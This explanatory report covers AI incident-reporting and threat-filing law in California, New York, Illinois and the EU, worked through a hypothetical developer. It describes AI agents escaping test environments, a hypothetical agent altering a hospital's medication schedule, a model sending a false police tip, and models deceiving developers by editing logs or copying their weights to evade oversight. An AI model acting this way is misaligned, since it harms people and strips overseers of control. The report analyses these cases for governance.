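# Mandatory incident reporting and threat filing for advanced AI

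## What are AI incident reports and threat filings, and who has to make them?

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after one of its AI systems has caused harm or, under some rules, nearly caused it. A threat filing is any document that a developer must by law publish or give to an authority before anything has gone wrong. It covers how outsiders might attack or misuse a system, or how the developer might lose control of it. "Threat filing" is an umbrella term, and the statutes use names such as framework, transparency report and risk summary.

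Both duties are new. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California adopted one that September. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois enacted its own in July 2026 with the same effective date, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three state acts apply to the few companies that train the largest models, while the EU's rules apply much more broadly.

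California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), imposes both duties. Before any incident, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models in-house. If a "critical safety incident" occurs, the developer must report it to the same office. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must file even earlier, notifying the Commission while the model is still in development, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

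### The starting position in the United States

Outside those state acts, American AI companies have few duties to disclose incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer from September, found no federal law aimed at developers of advanced AI and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. Ordinary business law still applies. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All fifty states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety.

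Each of those rules depends on something other than the AI's conduct: an investor's loss, a leaked record, a false claim. If a company sees alarming behaviour in a test and none of those things follows, it may owe nobody a word. (Merken and Scarcella describe California's act only as a risk-disclosure law and leave out its incident reports, so the gap is slightly narrower than their account suggests.)

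Federal policy has changed a little since then. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then assigned a defence official to design a process for doing so. But the written guidance that three federal agencies published the next day is voluntary.

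### Why legislatures want the reports

The simplest reason to require developers to report is that they have information the government doesn't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and co-authors, starts from this point in its abstract, which is on the website of IAPS, a policy institute. California's legislators gave a similar reason in the findings that open their act. They wrote that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

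Outsiders also learn about incidents late. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara writes that the public heard about that year's break-ins by AI agents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached, and AI firms that chose to disclose them. A British report made the same complaint about the UK, saying that the responsible department should find out about novel harms through a reporting process and "not through the news", as quoted in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

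A deadline's effect on late reporting is less clear. Hoefer describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

Reporting can also prevent repeat accidents. If one developer's test environment has a flaw, the next developer's may have the same one, and a report that circulates could spare the second firm the accident. Public databases of AI incidents don't serve this purpose well. Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information needed for safety learning, and that most top contributors to the best-known one come from civil society. Developers do have a private channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting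 Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but adds that details of its use are unclear. Kara notes that even the EU regime does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Current law seems to serve this purpose of reporting worst.

A legislature will find it hard to use reports for both learning and punishment, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems with both aims are rare, because the aims call for conflicting designs. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. One proposed answer is a safe harbour, which shields a company from some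 legal consequences if it reports candidly and on time. Kara recommends trying one.

### The parts of a reporting rule

Any reporting rule must specify who reports, which events require a report, how long the company has to file, who receives the report, what it must contain, who may read it, and what happens to a company that doesn't file.

Larkfield, an imaginary California developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, uses its newest model in-house to test software. On 2 March an agent running on that model leaves its test environment, enters a hospital's network and alters a medication schedule. A patient receives the wrong dose and falls ill. On 9 March a Larkfield engineer notices odd network traffic. On 12 March the company establishes that its agent caused the injury.

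Larkfield must report because it trained a model large enough for the law to cover. The hospital has no duty under California's act.

The trigger is the set of facts that makes an event reportable. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Larkfield's case fits "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", although the act never defines loss of control. If a nurse had caught the wrong dose before it injured anyone, that item would not apply. Only one item requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Kara reports that, according to California officials, the year's best-known break-in, by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face, did not meet the threshold.

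When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so Larkfield's report is due on 24 March if it discovered the incident on the 9th, when the traffic looked odd, or on 27 March if it discovered it on the 12th. New York's act, in the text from the New York State Senate, allows 72 hours and tries to settle when that period starts. It runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under both acts, the week before anyone noticed the incident does not count toward Larkfield's deadline.

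Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York. If lives are still in danger, Larkfield must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within a day. Neither act's reporting clause requires Larkfield to tell the hospital.

California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Larkfield could fill it in on one page. The act does not require an explanation of the cause, the agent's logs, or a repair plan.

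The report is exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain it by request. The state may share it with the legislature, the governor, federal bodies or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary that pools the cases and leaves out names.

If Larkfield files nothing, California can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its penalty clause mentions only large developers, although smaller ones must also report.

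Before March, Larkfield should also have sent the Office of Emergency Services a threat filing, which summarizes any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model evading oversight. An official with both the filing and the incident report could check whether the company had foreseen this failure.

### Incident, near miss, vulnerability, misuse

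An incident is an event, while a vulnerability is a flaw that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Wei and Heim define a hazard as a condition inside the system. A situation arises when the hazard meets the outside world, and it leads to either a near miss, which could have caused harm, or a harm event, which did. At Larkfield, the gap in the test environment was the hazard, and connecting that environment to the internet created the situation. If the nurse catches the dose, the outcome is a near miss. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harm events, but acknowledge that there was no consensus definition when they wrote.

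Misuse usually means using a system for a harmful purpose, but European law uses the word more broadly. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the EU AI Act's definitions, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, whether careless or malicious.

American federal agencies have recently drawn another distinction, between attacks on an AI system and harm that results from its misuse or malfunction. *AI incident response sketching problem space*, a set of slides from NIST, the US standards institute, proposes a separate category for each. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that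 compromise the limits their operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) If an attacker had planted hidden instructions for Larkfield's agent to read, the agent's actions would count as instructed under the guidance, and the primary cause would be the attack rather than a control failure.

A control incident need not hurt anyone, so a harmless escape from a test environment counts as an incident under the federal guidance. For Wei and Heim, it is at most a near miss. It is not a "serious incident" under Article 3, which requires a result such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The federal agencies use "near miss" to mean a control incident that almost happened, while Wei and Heim use it to mean harm that almost happened. These differences make totals of "AI incidents" from different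 sources hard to compare.

### Developers, deployers and the compute threshold

A developer builds a system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. For example, a bank that screens loan applicants with a system it bought is a deployer. The European term "provider" roughly means developer, but it also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. In the California and New York acts, however, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others. The company that deploys a model in that sense is normally its developer, and the bank has no duties under either act.

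To decide which developers to cover, the state acts measure training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, again and again until its outputs improve, and each addition or multiplication along the way is one operation. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine that performs a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to get there. Engineers often estimate the total for the main training run as

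operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the line. The statutes also count later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model can cross the line after its first release. A company that has begun training and intends to use that much compute is already a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" one, with heavier duties.

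CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, traces the use of such high thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It describes the unit as operations "per second", a common mistake, but the legal threshold is a total number of operations.

California's act uses training compute to decide which models it covers, though its concern is danger. The criteria for the act's required yearly review of its definitions suggest why: a company should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets these criteria fairly well, but it is a crude measure of danger. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. Only a handful of models were above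 the threshold in July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, which cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the "systemic risk" class. The Commission estimated in early 2025 that a training run of that size cost an eight-figure sum. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

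### Frontier, systemic risk, high-risk, high-impact

These four labels have different meanings. Two describe models by how powerful they are, and the other two describe systems by what people use them for and whom they could affect.

| Label | Which law uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | California, New York and Illinois acts | Models above 10^26 training operations |
| Systemic risk | EU AI Act | The most capable general-purpose models, with a presumption above 10^25 |
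| High-risk | EU AI Act | Systems in listed uses, such as hiring, or in regulated products |
| High-impact | South Korea's AI Basic Act; Canada's abandoned AI bill | Systems with large possible effects on people's safety or rights |

The main "high-risk" requirements are not yet in force because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU's phrase "high-impact capabilities" describes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and is unrelated to the Korean or Canadian label.

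One product can fall into several legal categories. If a recruitment firm in Paris sold a hiring tool built on Larkfield's model, the model would be a frontier model under California law and a systemic-risk model under EU law. The tool would be a high-risk system under EU law, with the recruitment firm as its provider and each employer that used it as a deployer.

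## What must developers tell governments about threats before anything goes wrong?

Security engineers plan their defences around a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, which defences are in place, and how much risk remains. California's act and the EU AI Act both require developers to disclose parts of a threat model, though neither requires a document by that name.

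### A threat model for stolen weights

Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary California developer, wants to stop anyone from copying the weights of its newest model. The weights are one very large file. A trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A thief who gets that file avoids the cost of training, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. The thief can also strip out safeguards, since many of them are in the weights, and pass on an unrestricted copy. Running the stolen model is cheap, at an estimated computing cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the research organisation RAND.

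RAND sorts possible attackers into five classes by resources: amateurs, professional opportunists, crime syndicates and insiders, leading state-backed groups on routine operations, and the most capable states on top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the strongest attackers, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft also treats the model itself as a possible insider, because a misaligned model might try to copy itself to outside systems.

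RAND lists 38 ways for attackers to get in, grouped into nine categories. Some are mundane, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords, while others involve bribery, a planted job candidate or an armed break-in. RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew on their views to rate how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. It rated eight routes as probably feasible only for state-level attackers. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and they disagreed most about the strongest attackers, so the ratings for those attackers are the least reliable. Each rating also describes a single attempt. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

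To protect the weights, Larkfield would first keep few copies and give few people access. It could also cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. The cap wouldn't protect copies kept elsewhere, and *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

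Some risk would remain whatever Larkfield did. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. Their task force hopes to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. A developer writing an honest threat model today would probably concede that a determined state could steal the weights. A company's research ideas can also leak even if the weights are never stolen, and some are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways such ideas could leak.

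### Who gets which filing

Between them, Larkfield and the Paris recruitment firm that builds on its model would have to produce the documents below. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Filing | Who receives it | When | Public? | Does anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | No assigned reviewer; the attorney general can sue |
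| California transparency report | Anyone, on the developer's website | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions | No assigned reviewer; the attorney general can sue |
| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No | The act creates no duty to review it |
| EU testing and risk documentation | AI Office | On request | No | The AI Office can demand it and test the model |
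| EU Code framework | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval; reassessed at least yearly | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office can |
| EU Code model report | AI Office | By release; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office can |
| EU high-risk system documentation (not yet in force) | National authorities | On request | No | Mostly the company itself; authorities can inspect |

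### California's three documents

California's filings all concern catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

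A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, so Larkfield would have to write something about its defences. It would not have to name the attackers or routes of attack it had considered, or say whether any of those routes might still work. It could also redact details to protect its trade secrets, its own security, public safety or national security. It would then have to describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act gives no office a specific power to request that version.

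Developers publish the transparency report with each new model. A smaller frontier developer need only list basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Larkfield could put all this in its system card, the technical description that developers already publish with a model. Because the definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, an assessment could include what a thief might do with a stolen model. Larkfield does not have to discuss theft separately, however.

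Only the internal-use summary goes to an official. The transparency report is not due until release, and a developer can use a powerful model in-house long before then. The summary covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. The act sets no minimum length or contents, and if Larkfield assessed nothing in a quarter, it would arguably have nothing to send. Theft by outsiders is not internal use, so the summary could omit that threat entirely. The summary would include the risk that a model might copy itself out while testing Larkfield's software, but only if Larkfield had assessed that risk and thought the harm could reach the statutory threshold.

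According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, replaced them with confidential summaries, and cut the maximum penalty for a violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers send the summaries through the secure portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The act restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. It requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries, though the office may well read them all. The clause that lets the state pass reports to the legislature or the federal government doesn't mention the summaries, and the yearly public report covers only incidents.

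In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the act's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risk while government bodies verify their claims. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.) For threat filings, the statute itself relies on companies' disclosures much more than it provides for checking them. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

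That may change. On 18 November the California governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In December legislators introduced bills that include independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, but these are not yet in force.

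### The European filings

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The developer records the results in technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office if asked, but the Act does not require it to submit results regularly.

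The regular filings come from the Code of Practice, which gives developers one voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, a signatory first writes a framework. The framework sorts each risk into tiers by what a model can do, describes the protections each tier would require, and estimates when the company will build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

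In the model report, which is much more detailed, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also include the evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can compare those samples with the company's account of them. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must submit an interim version with the justification without delay.

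The report is based on risk scenarios, which describe how a particular harm could come about. Signatories must write them for every systemic risk they identify, and four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. One of Larkfield's scenarios might be that a criminal group steals the weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack hospitals. The company then models the pathways to harm and describes the results in its report. According to the Code's glossary, this work is often called "threat modelling", but the Code uses "risk modelling" because the other term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. This glossary entry is the closest either jurisdiction comes to asking for a threat model by name.

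The Code also requires a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that the company's defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, among whom the Code counts AI models, and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The top-priority state operation in Thiergart and colleagues' draft has a hundred times as many people and roughly a thousand times as much money. Signatories must add "other expected threat actors", so whether the goal covers state attackers depends partly on whom the company says it expects.

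For weight theft, the model report would reveal most of Larkfield's threat model. It would name the attackers and describe every security measure, including encryption, background checks and a register of devices that hold the weights. If Larkfield had skipped a measure on the Code's list, it would have to explain how an alternative achieved the same objective. The report would describe the remaining risk less clearly, as part of the argument that this risk is acceptable. Outsiders would see at most a summary without the details that might help an attacker, and the Code calls for that summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

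The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests do not test whether a company's security works. A lack of staff may limit what the office can do. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

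The Act's robustness duties for high-risk systems cover a different kind of attack. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attempts to corrupt their training data, feed them inputs designed to cause mistakes, or extract confidential information. For example, an applicant might hide text in a CV to raise its score in the Paris firm's hiring tool. The firm would describe its protections in technical documentation before selling the tool and show the documentation to national authorities on request. For most listed uses, including hiring, providers assess their own compliance. These requirements were postponed and don't apply to the hiring tool until December 2027.

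### The federal filing of 2023

The United States had a federal threat filing for less than 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It set the initial reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

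Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, in which people try to draw out dangerous behaviour or find flaws, and what they had done about the results. They also had to report who owned and held the models' weights, and which physical and digital measures protected them. This second requirement addressed theft more directly than any in California's act. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

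### Ortega's national security case

Under all these rules, the threat filing and the incident report are largely separate documents with separate triggers. Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests joining them in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The case would support broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, with narrower ones, and support each of those with evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technical user without security training to find and exploit software flaws, and cite a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

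Any event that weakens a claim in the case is then a reportable incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed, investigates the cause, and can order all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

Ortega describes a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A developer finds that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to the grid's staff. The developer had claimed in its national security case that the model's safeguards would prevent such use, so the discovery counts as an incident, and the developer phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, it starts investigating the cause and finds that the attacker had discovered a new way past a safety filter, and that the developer had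 never tested for this kind of email fraud. It orders that developer and others with the same omission to amend their cases, and requires developers to run new tests before release.

The proposal has precedents in older industries. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, even though nothing suggested a meltdown. Ortega argues that AI companies need a similarly mechanical test. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead ..." certain harms, and Ortega argues that staff would have to guess how to apply this definition in an emergency.

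Weight security shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose Larkfield claims that every copy of its weights sits on a registered server, and an engineer finds one on a laptop. California's incident duty would not apply, because it covers unauthorised access to weights only if someone dies or is injured. If Larkfield's national security case included the claim about servers, Larkfield would have to report the laptop within a day, while there was still time to check who had used it. However, Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, with in-house use mentioned as a possible extension, so it might not cover Larkfield's hospital accident in March, which began with in-house testing.

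A bigger difficulty is that Ortega sets no standard of evidence for the word "weakens". Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its safeguards work, then receives a complaint that would be twice as likely if they didn't. The odds that the safeguards work drop from 19:1 to 9.5:1, and the developer's confidence drops to about 90%. The complaint has weakened the claim, so on a literal reading the developer must report it within 24 hours. A company with millions of users would receive evidence like this constantly. The rule needs a threshold, perhaps a level of confidence that the developer names in advance.

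The Code of Practice already contains a slower relative of this mechanism. A signatory must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification, and near misses are among the examples. "Materially" supplies a threshold, if a vague one. But the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for most updates, which is no use in an emergency. (Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents are separate.)

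### Paperwork and spies

Companies may write any of these filings to satisfy the rule and then forget them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", but acknowledges that the act holds developers to their own commitments. Holding them to those commitments can backfire, because if the state can fine Larkfield for breaking its own framework, Larkfield's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises few and vague.

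Ortega concedes that the national security case has the same weakness, since a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. The suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Broad claims would cover more events, but someone would have to decide during an emergency what "unacceptable" means, and Ortega objects to the same sort of guesswork in the OECD's definition. The remedy still seems worthwhile, though it makes the proposal less clear.

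California's act has some protection against empty filings. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising such concerns. The objection that filings are only paperwork still applies more strongly to California's framework than to the EU's model report, where an official can at least look at raw test samples.

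The other worry is espionage, and the model report is more exposed to it. RAND accepts that AI companies have information about their security that they cannot responsibly share, and it lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. Every signatory sends the AI Office a single document containing its security goal, its defences and its departures from the standard list. A spy who gained access to these reports could see which company had planned for the weakest attackers.

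It is hard to judge how much these reports would help a thief. The strongest states can probably learn a good deal about a company's defences on their own. Criminal groups would gain more from the archive but are less likely to break into it. The AI Office can require a secure channel for the reports, and EU law obliges it to keep them confidential, but a breach would still be possible. California runs less risk because it collects so little. An official who read Larkfield's internal-use summary might learn nothing about whether an outsider could steal the weights.

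## What must developers report in California, New York and Illinois?

Of the three state acts, only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must start reporting incidents to New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. All three acts define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, but they differ on how fast a company must report, whom it must report to, and what penalty it could face for failing to report.

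### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of California's act, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

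Weight theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. One minor injury is enough, because the act doesn't require a serious one. Property damage alone is not enough for either. If Larkfield's agent had deleted the hospital's billing records at a cost of $300 million, but every patient had still got the right dose, the company would not have had to report the incident to California as a loss of control.

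Property damage matters only for catastrophic risk, where it must exceed $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward that total. The act also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from the model's use with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The act is less clear about how much harm a materialised risk must cause. Suppose Larkfield had warned in its framework that its agents might attack a power grid, and they then attacked one and did $20 million of damage. An official could argue that the risk had materialised on a small scale. Larkfield could answer that the act defines the risk by the size of the damage, so the risk had not materialised at all. Larkfield probably has the better argument.

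Deception is the only ground for reporting that doesn't require harm, but it depends heavily on the developer's judgement. If Larkfield's model edits a log during routine coding work to hide its use of a forbidden password, it has deceived its developer outside a test. Larkfield must report this only if the behaviour also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Larkfield assesses itself, in private. If it decides that the behaviour was a quirk, it files nothing, and the state has no routine way to learn that the question came up. A model that deceives a customer or a hospital, but not its developer, falls outside this category.

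### California's deadlines, form and penalties

Under California's act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. The act does not define discovery, so a company that investigates slowly can argue that it had only suspicions until the investigation ended.

The separate 24-hour duty to alert the police or another suitable authority when lives are in danger applies only if there is already a critical safety incident. Suppose Larkfield spots the altered medication schedule before the nurse's morning round. Lives are at risk, but nobody has been harmed, so no loss-of-control incident has occurred and, on a literal reading, the 24-hour duty doesn't apply. It would apply once one patient had fallen ill and others were still in danger. Any sensible company would phone the hospital anyway, but this is an odd way to write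 an emergency rule. The bill's history, described below, probably explains it.

The four-item form records only what the company knows when it files. A developer that learns more afterwards "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. Larkfield could blame a software bug on day 15, discover on day 30 that its agent had bypassed a control, and leave the original report unchanged. The act's ban on misleading statements might not apply, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

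The Cal OES portal accepts reports from the public as well as developers, so the hospital could alert the state before Larkfield did. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The act gives it no specific power to demand further documents or investigate the cause.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit, and they said the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. That is a strong reason for secrecy during an incident and a weaker one several years later, but the exemption has no end date.

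The office sends an anonymised yearly summary to the legislature and the governor. The act covers so few companies that anonymity will be hard to keep. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the developer. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For both reasons, the early reports may contain little more than a count of incidents.

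Only California's attorney general can sue over a missing report. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for Larkfield. As in New York and Illinois, smaller frontier developers face no fine for failing to report.

California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override the duty to report.

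### How California's bill became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An early version passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0. The bill then changed a great deal in the Assembly, as two committee analyses written eight weeks apart show.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version of the bill with a much wider trigger. Developers would have had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody got hurt. They would also have had to report loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, and deception whether or not it pointed to a catastrophe. Reports would have gone to the attorney general.

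At that hearing, the committee proposed adding the 24-hour emergency rule and an annual audit. The emergency rule made more sense when a theft of weights counted as an incident in itself, because a developer could then warn the police before the thief used the model. For the audit, an outside firm would have checked whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow.

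Legislators had dropped the audits by 11 September. A later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They had also limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

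A few changes, however, made the bill stricter. The final act lowers the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July text to more than 50. It also requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whereas the committee's July amendments would have limited the bill to developers with over $100 million in revenue. The form also gained its question about internal use.

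The act's whistleblower chapter retains part of a wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts even if it causes only property damage. This doesn't expand the company's duty to report, because the chapter uses the definition only to identify which employees it protects.

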